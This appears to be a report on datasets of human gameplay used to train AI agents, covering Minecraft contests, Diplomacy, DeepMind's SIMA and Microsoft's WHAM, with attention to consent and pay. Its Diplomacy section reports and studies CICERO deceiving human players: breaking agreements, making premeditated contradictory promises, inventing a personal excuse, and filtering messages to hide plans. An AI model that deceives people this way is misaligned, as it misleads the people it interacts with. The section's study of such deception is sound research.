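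To score the agents, the organisers had two of them attempt the same task from the same starting point. A person watched both videos and decided which agent had done better. The organisers entered the answers into TrueSkill, a rating system similar to the one used in chess, which also estimates how uncertain each rating is. In 2021 they rescaled the ratings so that no single task would dominate the result:

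score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

In this formula, x is an agent's rating on a task, μ is the contestants' average rating and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely their ratings spread. The minimum of 1 is there because σ is tiny when all the agents are about equally bad, and dividing by it would turn trivial differences into large ones. On the house task in 2021, every score fell between −0.12 and 0.18, and Shah and colleagues conclude that nobody had made much progress.

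The judges that year called 80 per cent of the pairs a draw. For 2022 the organisers recruited new judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and tested their knowledge of Minecraft. Judges also had to explain each choice in at least 100 characters, which helped the organisers remove careless answers. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that draws fell to between 27 and 44 per cent, depending on the task. The agents had also improved, which may explain part of the fall.

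The 2022 data contain 3,049 comparisons by 65 judges, who spent 273 hours on them. For each pair, the judges also answered narrower questions, such as which player chose the better place for a waterfall and which seemed more human-like. Including those answers, the data contain 27,905 judgements. The organisers paid $3.75 per comparison and expected each to take 15 minutes. Each took about five minutes on average, so the pay came to about $44 an hour.

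### How far the agents fell short of people

Two members of the research team also did the tasks, and the judges compared their videos with the agents'. These are some of the 2022 scores, where higher is better:

| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
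| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Behaviour cloning from VPT | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

The scores measure how agents perform relative to one another, not how often they succeed, so a score of 2.28 doesn't mean that a person builds houses twice as well as GoUp's agent. But the people were clearly ahead on every task, and no agent beat them on any of the narrower questions.

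GoUp's lead on the house task came largely from its programmers, who wrote scripts for the parts of each task that they could describe and trained image-recognition models to find things such as animals and places for a fence. UniTeam relied more directly on the recordings. Its agent searched them for the moment most similar to its own situation, copied what the player had done next, and searched again when the two situations became too different.

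The narrower questions showed weaknesses that a test of success alone would have missed. GoUp's agent made waterfalls at close to the human rate, but it chose worse locations and took worse pictures. A single narrow question can also mislead. Milani and colleagues expect even an agent that acts at random to do well on the question about causing the least harm.

BASALT produced little evidence that people's comparisons could train an agent to do these tasks. In 2022 a team called KAIROS combined cloning with a reward model fitted to people's choices between videos. Its average score was −0.36, slightly below the plain clone's −0.32. The contest allowed each team at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of computing for all four tasks, which may have been too little. DeepMind's team had millions of marks to learn from, and its agent in the Playhouse did improve through feedback.

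The quality of the comparisons matters too. NotYourRL, the team that came third in 2021, ran out of time to ask people and generated its comparisons automatically. It ranked clips of people above clips of agents, trained agents above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. A reward model trained on these comparisons predicted the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time, but training with it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left the model out of its entry. A model can predict most of these comparisons by distinguishing people from agents, without learning what makes a good waterfall.

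### Voices in a shared world

The MineRL, VPT and BASALT datasets contain no recordings of speech. *PLAICraft* (He, Weilbach and colleagues, 2025) was designed to record people playing and talking together. Players open the game in a web browser, but it runs on a rented machine in a data centre. That machine records the screen, the game's sound, the player's microphone, and keyboard and mouse input, all timed by the same clock. The recording software therefore has no access to the player's own computer.

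Everyone plays in the same world, which has run for two years without a reset. Players can hear others within 48 blocks. About ten players built a shared base over a year. The recordings also contain arguments, theft and deliberate damage to other people's property, despite moderators' efforts.

The PLAICraft researchers set no tasks and encourage people to treat the server as ordinary Minecraft. But the microphone stays on, and the service uses a language model to analyse transcripts of the conversations and rewards sociable players with extra time to play alone. How much people talk is therefore partly a response to the reward. MineRL avoided this problem in survival play by rewarding players only for the time they spent.

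He and colleagues had recorded more than 13,300 hours of play by 18,117 people when they revised the paper in 2026. The median participant played one session of about four minutes, and 85 per cent played for less than half an hour in total. The public dataset includes only people who played for at least five hours, which leaves 5,525 hours from 232 people, or about 1 per cent of the participants.

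The paper describes all participants as volunteers. Most of the play came from Minecraft fans, whom the team reached through posters, advertisements and online videos. Some participants were undergraduates who earned course credit, and members of the development team contributed several hundred hours of play.

Participants or their guardians consented to the recording, and the team also obtained consent to release the data. The university's research ethics board reviews the study routinely and considers the risk to participants minimal. A separate review covered privacy. The team anonymises identifying details, but He and colleagues acknowledge that voice recordings are difficult to anonymise completely. The team removes other people's voices from each player's microphone track. The track of what the player heard still has other players' voices, so it can include people whose own sessions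 are not in the release.

### Minecraft agents in 2026

The VPT and BASALT scores are for agents from 2021 and 2022. VPT's main agent could not take instructions, because it chose its actions based only on what had appeared on the screen. Newer agents accept written instructions. STEVE-1 adds this ability to the VPT policy, while JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA build on a seven-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The old recordings remain useful, and Zhang and colleagues reused some of VPT's in their own dataset.

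According to Wang and colleagues, most specialised game-playing agents in 2026 react quickly but plan poorly, while general-purpose models plan well but have had few systematic tests of their control over a game. In their own tests of 47 models, planning future actions and breaking a large goal into steps proved harder than deciding what to do at the current moment. These tests covered many games, so they do not rank the 2026 models on Minecraft. The published BASALT ratings do not either, because they cover only agents from the 2021 and 2022 contests.

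In a test by He and colleagues, four openly available agents received very simple written instructions, such as to press the A key. Each agent had a single action, lasting a twentieth of a second, to respond. OpenHA pressed exactly the right key in 17 of 100 attempts and JARVIS-VLA in one. STEVE-1 never did, nor did the general gaming model from Yue and colleagues, which had not been trained on Minecraft. These agents have managed complex tasks in Minecraft, as He and colleagues note, so the test measures their response to unusual instructions more than how well they play.

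## Diplomacy: learning negotiation from players who may lie

Diplomacy is a board game in which players negotiate in private and may break their promises. Records of the game contain both the players' messages and their moves, which do not always match. In 2022 Meta used an archive of these records to train CICERO, an agent that negotiates with people in English. Training it simply to imitate the messages would have taught it to imitate the lies too, so its developers needed a way to learn from sometimes dishonest players.

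### How the game works

Each of the seven players controls a European power, starting in 1901. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Players with more centres can keep more armies and fleets, and a player with 18 centres wins. Most games end without an outright winner, either by agreement or on a fixed date.

Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, and then everyone submits orders at the same time. An attack on an occupied region usually fails unless another unit supports it, and that unit can belong to a different player. Suppose Germany wants to take Sweden from a Russian fleet, and England has a fleet in neighbouring Norway. With English support, Germany has two units against one and takes Sweden. If England promises support but sends its fleet elsewhere, the attack fails, and Germany finds out too late to change its orders.

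### Why CICERO needed human games

In a two-player game such as chess, an agent can in principle become unbeatable by playing against itself. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that this guarantee disappears when players need allies. An agent that practises only with copies of itself may settle on habits that people don't share, and more computing power would not fix this. Human play helped AlphaStar find good strategies in StarCraft II, and in Diplomacy it also shows an agent what human allies expect.

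The website webDiplomacy gave Meta's team data from 125,261 games. Of these, 40,408 included dialogue, with a total of 12,901,662 messages. Before sharing the data, the site removed players' identities and ran software to delete personal details. On 100 games that people had redacted by hand, the software missed nothing. Meta's team did not release the messages publicly.

### Matching messages to moves

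CICERO has a planner that chooses moves and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that writes messages. The team trained the language model to predict each message in the archive from the conversation so far, the state of the board and the sender's rating. They also gave it an "intent", meaning the moves that the sender and the recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended with that message. During play, the planner supplies the intent for the current turn, and the language model writes a message consistent with it.

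The archive contains no intents, so the team had to infer them. The moves players made were a poor guide, because a player might have lied or changed plans later in the conversation. The team instead trained a separate model to predict moves from conversations, leaving out turns in which a player had probably lied. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team found these turns. They used a language model to estimate how likely someone was to write a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn, and removed the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores. In a test on 194 messages, the inferred intents matched the message's content 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method.

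The lies stayed in the dialogue model's training data. If England offered to support Germany into Sweden and then attacked Germany, the intent inferred from the message should still be to support Germany. The dialogue model therefore learned how people offer support, whether or not they mean it. CICERO was supposed to make such an offer only when its planned moves included that support.

CICERO also filtered its messages before sending them. Sixteen classifiers were trained to detect nonsense by distinguishing real messages from altered ones, such as messages with the wrong place name. In the games against people, they rejected 53 per cent of the messages they checked. Another filter removed messages that contradicted the intended move.

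Another filter screened for honest messages that revealed too much, such as telling a player about a planned attack. It estimated how each of eight possible messages would change the recipient's moves. If the choice of message made enough difference to CICERO's expected score, the filter discarded the worst three. CICERO could therefore hide its plans even when it wasn't supposed to lie about them.

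### Planning that stays close to human play

To choose its moves, CICERO had to predict what everyone else would do. A behaviour clone alone was unreliable, partly because it could learn misleading links between what people say and what they do. CICERO instead used a method called piKL, which assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. For player i, the objective is

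Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies, and uᵢ is the player's expected score. The policy τᵢ, called the anchor, is a clone of human play that takes the conversation into account. As in AlphaStar's training, the KL term, D_KL, penalises a policy for moving away from the clone, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each action a the probability

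πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) exp(Qᵢ(a)/λ)

where Qᵢ(a) is the expected score from that action. Suppose people choose one move 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, and the less popular move is worth 0.1 more, on a scale where the maximum score is 1. With λ = 1, the policy chooses the better move 32 per cent of the time, barely more often than people do. With λ = 0.1 it does so 54 per cent of the time, and with λ = 0.01 almost always.

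CICERO used values of λ from about 0.001 to 0.3 to predict other players, because some stick to human habits more than others. For its own moves it used 0.003, a penalty so weak that a move people would make a tenth as often as another needed to be worth only about 0.007 more for CICERO to prefer it. Because the anchor depends on the conversation, the same penalty made CICERO more likely to keep its promises, but a modest gain could outweigh it.

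The method had already worked in Diplomacy without messages. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that a piKL agent with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as a clone and scored much higher. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then used a similar penalty to train an agent called Diplodocus, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games.

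The penalty still allowed unusual play. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on CICERO, recalls Diplodocus moving into one of Austria's home centres early in a game, which players often treat as an act of war.

### Forty games against people

CICERO played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Each player's share of a game's score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held at the end, so ten centres earned four times as much as five. CICERO averaged 25.8 per cent, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Meta AI (2022) announced it as the first AI to play Diplomacy at a human level.

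The site told users that it took part in AI research, but CICERO's opponents did not know they were playing against an AI. The researchers wanted to see whether it could pass as a person, and in earlier experiments some players had tried to identify the AI to attack it. Afterwards the team told all the players and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

CICERO could have won through better tactics, so a high score doesn't show that it negotiated well. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games between copies of CICERO, some of which could send messages. The most useful form of communication added an average of only 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, too little to distinguish from no effect. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. But this test may understate how much talking helps in games with people, because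 Brown and colleagues found that copies of CICERO hardly responded to extra messages.

### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues described CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" because it was designed so that each message fit the move it planned to make that turn. But CICERO could change its plan after sending a message, and the intents for later turns came from a model that imitated people.

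In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game records and concluded that CICERO was an expert liar. In one game CICERO, playing as France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated, because CICERO made the plan with Germany before the promise to England. In another game it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. Once, after a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

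These records show that CICERO misled people, but not why. Separate computers handled its conversations with different players, so the promises to Germany and England may not have been part of one plan. But CICERO did filter messages by how they would affect the recipient's moves. The girlfriend story was probably an imitation of human chat. Brown and colleagues report that the dialogue model often invented details about its personal life because players in the archive talked about theirs. The broken agreement with Russia fits an objective that only slightly penalized breaking a promise.

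Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often such things happened. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and CICERO playing the other powers, and paid players at least $70 a game. CICERO won 20 of the games. Players knew that some opponents were AI. They entered their planned moves before negotiations began, and marked their own lies and any messages they thought were lies.

The researchers then used software to compare messages with moves. It counted a commitment as broken if a player promised a move and didn't make it, and persuasion as successful if a player made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

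| | CICERO to people | People to CICERO | People to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | – | 7.1% |
| Messages the sender marked as lies | – | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Messages with a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

Each percentage for admitted lies is a share of the messages sent to that type of recipient. Wongkamjan and colleagues instead divide by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7 and 0.6 per cent and makes the gap look larger.

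People suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke about half as many commitments as they did. They may have been suspicious partly because they distrusted AI, since they became good at identifying CICERO. The commitment figures are uncertain, because only about half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were real. They still suggest that CICERO usually kept its word about moves in the current turn, but they don't refute Park and colleagues, whose examples include promises of alliance that the software could not check.

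### What players' own labels add

Comparing players' promises with their moves cannot separate a lie from an honest change of mind, and it misses lies about anything other than moves. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues therefore asked players to label messages during twelve games. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and recipients marked whether they believed it. The dataset contains 17,289 messages, of which about 4.5 per cent are lies, according to *PU-Lie* (2025), which describes a lie detector trained on it. In one lie that a record of moves could not reveal, Italy assures another player that they are friends and that everything Italy has said all game was true.

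*Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorts the lies in the same dataset by type and finds that deception about moves accounts for less than 1.7 per cent of all messages. Checking players' promises against their moves would therefore catch fewer than two in five lies.

The labels also reveal lies that the victim never noticed. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, people marked 162 messages from other people as lies, but these included only five of the 45 lies that senders had admitted. Removing every suspected message would have left 40 admitted lies in the data and discarded 157 messages that their senders had not marked as lies. CICERO's training had a similar weakness, because its method for finding lies looked for situations in which a player was likely to complain.

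The labels depend on players truthfully reporting their lies to the researchers. They also take effort to collect, and there are only twelve labelled games, compared with 40,408 games with dialogue in Meta's archive. Because the rules allow lying, a labelled lie may not reflect the player's values outside the game.

### Human games and newer language models

Researchers still use the webDiplomacy archive to study how language models negotiate. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, had a language model label messages from about 4,000 human games for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, apologising and building rapport. Players who used these tactics more tended to gain more supply centres in that year of the game. The strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was a modest 0.24, and it doesn't show that the messages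 caused the gains.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned three language models on 18,420 turns of dialogue from periods in which players gained centres. The models' mix of tactics became more like people's, but the models still differed from people in how often they reassured others or shared personal thoughts. The researchers did not test whether the models played better.

They also did not measure whether the models became more deceptive, and the eight tactics do not include lying. Selecting dialogue from successful players can favour lies that worked. CICERO's developers had at least tried to keep deceptive turns from distorting the link between messages and moves.

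General-purpose language models may be able to play Diplomacy without training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software for testing any language model on the full game, whereas CICERO needed extensive training on human games. The paper cites a finding that CICERO won mainly through strategy, and suggests that special training in communication may therefore matter less than researchers had thought. Records of human negotiation would still be useful for checking whether these models bargain, persuade and lie as people do.

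## Play commissioned by laboratories: DeepMind's SIMA and later datasets

In the Diplomacy archive, players ask each other for help, and their moves show whether they got it. Most game records contain no such requests, so a laboratory that wants an agent to follow instructions usually has to commission recordings. From 2020 DeepMind paid people to instruct each other in a simulated room full of toys, and it later used the same method in commercial games. In 2026 researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent described two large datasets of play in which AI models wrote the instructions afterwards.

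### Requests in a simulated house

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) describes the Playroom, an L-shaped room whose toys and furniture changed with every round. The players were contractors recruited through Google's internal labelling platform. They received consent forms under the rules of HuBREC, DeepMind's ethics committee for research on people, and were paid a fixed hourly rate, which the paper doesn't give. According to *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), a separate DeepMind study, HuBREC is an internal committee staffed and chaired by academics from outside the company.

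In each round one player, the setter, saw a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something". Some prompts added a condition, such as referring to objects by colour. The setter looked around the room, made up a request that fitted the prompt and typed it to a second player, the solver, who tried to carry it out. Each round lasted at most two minutes. The organisers seated the two groups apart, swapped the roles every half hour and changed the pairs every hour. They collected 610,608 rounds, with 320,144 differently worded requests.

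The Playhouse, which followed in 2021, had several rooms and five-minute sessions. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2021) explains why the team used prompts instead of free play or full scripts. Adults take simple skills such as recognising objects for granted, so free play might seldom show those skills separately. Players might also settle into a few favourite activities, or bring in biases that the team didn't want the agent to learn. Full scripts would have required the researchers to think of every useful request in advance. Prompts let the researchers choose the skills while leaving players to supply the variety. Setters also had some sessions without a prompt, but their requests still had to resemble the prompted ones.

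The Playhouse recordings total 2.94 years of play and contain 778,808 different instructions. DeepMind trained an agent on them, mainly by behaviour cloning. People then played as setters with the agent as solver, without trying to make the agent fail. They judged more than 70 per cent of the interactions successful, about three-quarters of the rate for human solvers.

The team could also order recordings of a skill the agent lacked. For example, the agent could not clear a table because the original recordings did not include that command. About one hour of new demonstrations brought it close to its best possible performance. The agent also learned to name the colour of a drum and to lift it from less than 12 hours of new play, although no drum had appeared before.

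### What people's judgements added

DeepMind collected demonstrations before feedback because an untrained agent would rarely succeed, leaving judges few successes to mark. A judge might have to watch about a thousand attempts to see one success. If an agent has first learned to imitate the demonstrations and succeeds most of the time, judges can mark both successes and failures.

Raters in the 2022 feedback study marked moments of progress and error in recorded sessions. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf should each get a positive mark, while picking up a different object or wandering into the wrong room should get a negative one. Raters made about 14 marks per session across 364,690 sessions.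 Most sessions had only one rater, so disagreements between raters usually went unrecorded.

The agent then practised against recorded setters. The software restored the room from an old session and replayed everything the setter had said and done, while the agent acted freely and the reward model scored it. This method needed no live partners, but a replayed setter can't answer a question, so it taught the agent little about conversation. The agent improved more on physical tasks than on answering questions.

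In live sessions, the agent trained with feedback succeeded 89 per cent of the time, or 93 per cent of the human rate. The 2021 clone had reached 75 per cent of the human rate in a similar test. The two tests used different sessions and slightly different agents, but the comparison suggests that feedback closed most of the gap with humans. On a fixed set of 162 difficult requests, the agent also beat a clone with more than twice as many parameters, so extra size doesn't explain the improvement.

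The researchers also trained an agent on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks. It did well on those tasks but poorly on requests that people had made up. In another experiment, the researchers focused on building towers and ran two rounds of play, marking and retraining. After the second round, raters judged the agent successful more often than they judged people successful.

The researchers acknowledge that people find it easiest to judge what has just happened, and that the reward model treats every mark as equally important. An agent trained this way may avoid a step that looks like a setback, even when the request requires it.

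### SIMA and the game studios

Abilities learned in one simulated house may not carry over to other places, so the SIMA project (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent) used many worlds. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's aim of building an agent that could follow any instruction in any 3D world. The agent sees the same screen as a human player and uses a keyboard and mouse, so developers don't have to build a separate connection for each game.

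DeepMind made agreements with the developers of the games it used for training. It looked for games in which players explore and build freely, and avoided those with harmful content "such as extreme violence or biases". This kept some violence out of the recordings from the start, whereas a developer using an archive has to find and remove it later. But DeepMind screened whole games, not what players did in them, and one of the games it chose was Goat Simulator 3, in which most quests involve causing havoc. The researchers also limited this work to single-player interactions, so the recordings don't show how people treat other players in a shared world.

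*SIMA 2* (2025) describes the next version, which DeepMind built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. DeepMind trained the agent in three research environments, including the Playhouse, and seven commercial games, among them No Man's Sky, Satisfactory and Valheim. It licensed the games specifically for this work. All participants gave informed consent and were paid for their time, though the paper doesn't report the amount.

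The team collected most of the demonstrations in two ways. Some people played freely on their own, then watched the recording and described what they had done. Others played in pairs, as in the Playhouse, with a setter who watched the screen and gave instructions while a solver controlled the character. The difference affects what the agent learns. Suppose a player looking for water wanders into a cave and later writes "enter the cave". The description matches the actions but didn't cause them, and it leaves out what the player wanted. In the paired recordings the instruction always comes first, but each recording takes two people's time.

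Neither kind of recording shows what a player was thinking. DeepMind selected a relatively small number of good examples and had a larger Gemini model write reasoning and dialogue for them. SIMA 2's explanations of its plans to users therefore come from Gemini's general training and this generated text, not from players' accounts of their decisions.

People also helped set the tasks for reinforcement learning. Contractors started at random points in a game, explored, and suggested tasks a player could do from there. The team removed tasks that people couldn't finish within a time limit. The agent then trained on the rest and earned rewards when software confirmed it had succeeded.

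### Success against people and in unseen games

In the games used for training, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to the human rate. It was still clearly worse than people at gathering resources and combat. Software checked many tasks by reading text on the screen. For tasks it couldn't check, five people rated each video.

The human scores came from people who already knew the games from data collection. They faced the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and often ran out of time because they were slow to start, the connection lagged or the controls were awkward. They did better without the limits. The result therefore shows that SIMA 2 is nearly as good as experienced players at short tasks under time pressure, but not that it plays the games as well as they do.

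DeepMind also tested the agent in ASKA, in which players build a Viking village, and on 50 tasks in Minecraft. It had kept both games out of the gameplay training. *SIMA 2* reports robust generalisation to unfamiliar worlds. ASKA is probably the better test, because the internet is full of material about Minecraft and Gemini could already recognise many of its objects. ASKA came out in 2024, but it shares gathering, crafting and building with the training games. The team also tried SIMA 2 in realistic scenes generated by Genie 3, a world model, but didn't measure success rates there.

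Other agents have done badly outside the games they learned from. Wang and colleagues tested three specialised game-playing agents, not including SIMA 2, on recordings from the 21 games in GameHorizon. The agents had to produce the right actions for a short instruction, and software matched their output to one of four options. They scored between 22 and 28 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. One of them, JARVIS-VLA, scored 54 per cent on Minecraft recordings like those it had trained on. The general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra scored 69 per cent on the GameHorizon questions, but its task was easier because it could choose an answer directly.

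### Tencent's datasets: human players, machine-written instructions

For GameHorizon, published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues recruited 100 players, trained them to use the recording software, and collected 5,000 hours of play, an average of 50 hours each. A model that handles both images and text, rather than human setters, then wrote about 6.2 million instructions from the recorded video. The instructions describe the play at three levels: an operation lasting one to five seconds, a goal lasting one or two minutes, and a strategy lasting five to eight minutes. For the two shorter levels, the model also received the players' recorded inputs, which helped it identify actions that are hard to see on the screen.

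These instructions were written after the play, like the descriptions of solo play in SIMA 2. But SIMA 2's players knew what they had been trying to do, while a model has to infer the goal from behaviour and may describe aimless wandering as a deliberate search.

The instructions helped models predict what players would do next. In a test of four models, accuracy rose from 34.6 per cent with images alone to 41.8 per cent with instructions at all three levels. Some of this gain may come from hindsight, because the model that wrote each two-minute goal had seen the whole two minutes.

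Wang and colleagues mention no rule against violent games. Their dataset includes 566 hours of Grand Theft Auto V and about 1,390 hours of five shooters, which together make up 39 per cent of the recordings. SIMA's developers screened games for content before collecting any play. The filters in GameHorizon removed low-quality material, such as long scenes without player input.

Zhang and colleagues achieved variety more cheaply with AceAction-5M, published in November 2026, by using public data for 40 of its 42 games. Tencent staff who agreed to be recorded played the other two, the shooters Peacekeeper Elite and Valorant. All the staff held at least a "Gold" competitive rank, and the researchers anonymised their recordings.

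Zhang and colleagues also used a model to write instructions, but they criticise GameHorizon's fixed time ranges, which can split one long goal or merge several short ones. Their model starts a new segment when the player's objective or target changes. Two other models then checked every description, and the researchers discarded any that either model rejected. Eight people reviewed 500 of the remaining recordings, and 95.8 per cent of their reviews were passes. The reviewers checked the descriptions against the video and the inputs, but they couldn't check them against what the player had intended.

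An agent may not need thousands of hours of demonstrations if it can practise afterwards. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 16.4 hours of play from public datasets and in-house recordings, then trained its agents by reinforcement learning in sixteen purpose-built games that kept score automatically. On 300 Minecraft tasks, the smaller agent's success rate rose from 10.5 to 38.3 per cent, although Minecraft wasn't one of the practice games. This method works for skills that software can score, such as aiming and driving, but people are still needed to judge an agent on requests that no programmer foresaw, as they did for the Playhouse agent.

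### Consent, pay and the limits of made-to-order play

A laboratory that commissions play deals with the players directly, so it can ask for their consent before recording anything. The published details vary widely:

| Recordings | Who played | Consent | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, 2020 | Contractors from Google's labelling platform | Consent forms under the ethics committee's rules | Fixed hourly rate, amount not given |
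| Playhouse, 2021 and 2022 | Not described | No details | No details |
| SIMA 2, 2025 | Participants, including Google contractors | Informed consent | Paid for their time, amount not given |
| GameHorizon, 2026 | 100 experienced players | No details | No details |
| AceAction-5M, 2026 | Full-time staff, for the newly recorded part | Staff consented | No details |

OpenAI published the $20 an hour it paid VPT's contractors, but none of the papers in the table gives a pay rate. Outsiders can't check the terms for GameHorizon's players because too little detail is available, though the players may have been paid and given consent. AceAction-5M's players worked for the company that wanted the recordings, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how staff could refuse.

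Commissioning play also gives developers the players' actual inputs, but from far fewer people. GameHorizon recorded 100 players, compared with more than 18,000 for PLAICraft. With only 100 players, one person's habits can make up a noticeable part of a dataset.

Commissioned play also contains less spontaneous behaviour. A Playhouse solver's play shows how a person puts a duck on a shelf, but not whether that person would have chosen to. Setters had more freedom, though mostly within the limits of a prompt. The solo play in SIMA 2 is closer to ordinary gaming, but those players still knew they were producing data for a laboratory, which had chosen the game.

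## Bleeding Edge: a commercial game recorded under its user agreement

Microsoft trained WHAM, a model that generates gameplay for game designers, on recorded matches of the online game Bleeding Edge. Unlike the people who played for SIMA, who knew that a laboratory wanted their recordings, these players were customers, and the permission to record them was in the user agreement they accepted before playing. Microsoft's researchers also used the recordings to train an agent to copy the players, then used feedback to make it favour one of the players' behaviours.

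### What the servers recorded

Bleeding Edge is a four-on-four fighting game with thirteen playable characters. Ninja Theory, a studio in Microsoft's Xbox division, released it in 2020. Engadget's *Microsoft trained an AI model on a game no one played* describes it as a commercial flop that the studio stopped updating in less than a year.

The servers saved each match as a replay containing the game's internal state and every player's controller inputs. According to Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, the replays let players watch their matches, for fun or to improve, and also supported research. Microsoft's researchers turned the replays into video and used a timecode from the game to synchronise it with the inputs. They didn't need pseudo-labels because they had the players' real inputs.

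The main account of the data is *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues, Nature, 2025). The paper uses 60,986 matches from September 2020 to October 2022. Each match yields a separate recording for each player, which makes about 500,000 recordings and more than seven years of play. The paper also gives a total of 1.4 billion frames at ten frames a second, which comes to only 4.4 years, and doesn't explain the difference. A smaller dataset covers about one year of play on a single map, Skygarden.

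To anonymise the data, the researchers removed players' Xbox user IDs. They also removed errors and recordings of inactive players.

### What the players agreed to

The Nature paper says that an end-user licence agreement covered the data collection, and that players "agreed when logging in to play the game for the first time". It doesn't quote the agreement, but Engadget reports that a clause allowed Microsoft to record online matches. The researchers used the recordings under a separate data-sharing agreement with Ninja Theory, with approval from their institution's review board.

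The researchers interviewed 27 game makers, who gave informed consent and received either a £40 voucher or invitations to two technical talks. The paper's ethics statement uses the word "consented" for these game makers but not for the players. The paper mentions no separate request to the players and no payment to them.

In November 2026 another Microsoft team described the same recordings differently, writing in *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* that the data was collected "with the players' consent" (Stevenson, Bignell and colleagues, 2026). The paper doesn't mention asking the players again, so the phrase probably means that they accepted the licence agreement. Whether that is meaningful consent is open to dispute.

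Microsoft did not publish the full dataset. An impact assessment raised concerns about sharing recordings of a game that was still on sale and might have active players. Ninja Theory owns the recordings and licensed them to the researchers for research only. The public can download the trained model and a sample of 1,024 ten-second recordings.

### What game makers wanted

Kanervisto and colleagues wanted to build a model that would help people develop ideas for games. They interviewed staff from eight studios in 90-minute sessions, in groups of three or four. Each group tried a mock-up of an AI design tool whose results the researchers had scripted. The researchers had planned to ask how designers would like to give such a tool instructions, but the designers were more concerned with what made existing AI hard to use in their work.

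They wanted new ideas that still followed the rules and style of their game. They also wanted to make many small changes by hand, because they often couldn't say what was right until they saw it. The researchers drew three aims from this:

- Consistency: the generated play follows the game's rules, so characters don't walk through walls.
- Diversity: the model produces a range of plausible continuations from the same starting point.
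- Persistence: something a designer adds to the picture stays there.

The interviews left out designers who reject AI, because the researchers chose only studios that used AI tools or planned to. All eight studios came from a Microsoft programme for start-ups. Most participants were in the United States or Britain, and three of the 27 were women.

### Pictures and button presses in one sequence

Microsoft Research's *Introducing Muse* gives Muse as the public name of the World and Human Action Model (WHAM). WHAM works much like a language model, which predicts the next token, or small unit of text, but its tokens represent pictures and controller inputs.

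An image encoder turns each frame into 540 tokens, chosen from 16,384 codes for visual patterns. The controller adds 16 tokens, one for each of the 12 buttons and four joystick axes. The researchers divide each axis's positions into 11 steps. One moment of play therefore takes 556 tokens. The model processes one second of play at a time, which is ten moments, or 5,560 tokens.

WHAM learns to predict each token from the earlier ones in its one-second window. Predicting controller tokens is ordinary behaviour cloning, while predicting picture tokens also makes WHAM a world model, which predicts how an environment will change after an action. A designer can supply the controller inputs and let WHAM generate the pictures, or let it generate both.

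Controller inputs make up 16 of every 556 tokens, less than 3 per cent, so the training objective depends mostly on the pictures.

### Testing the three aims

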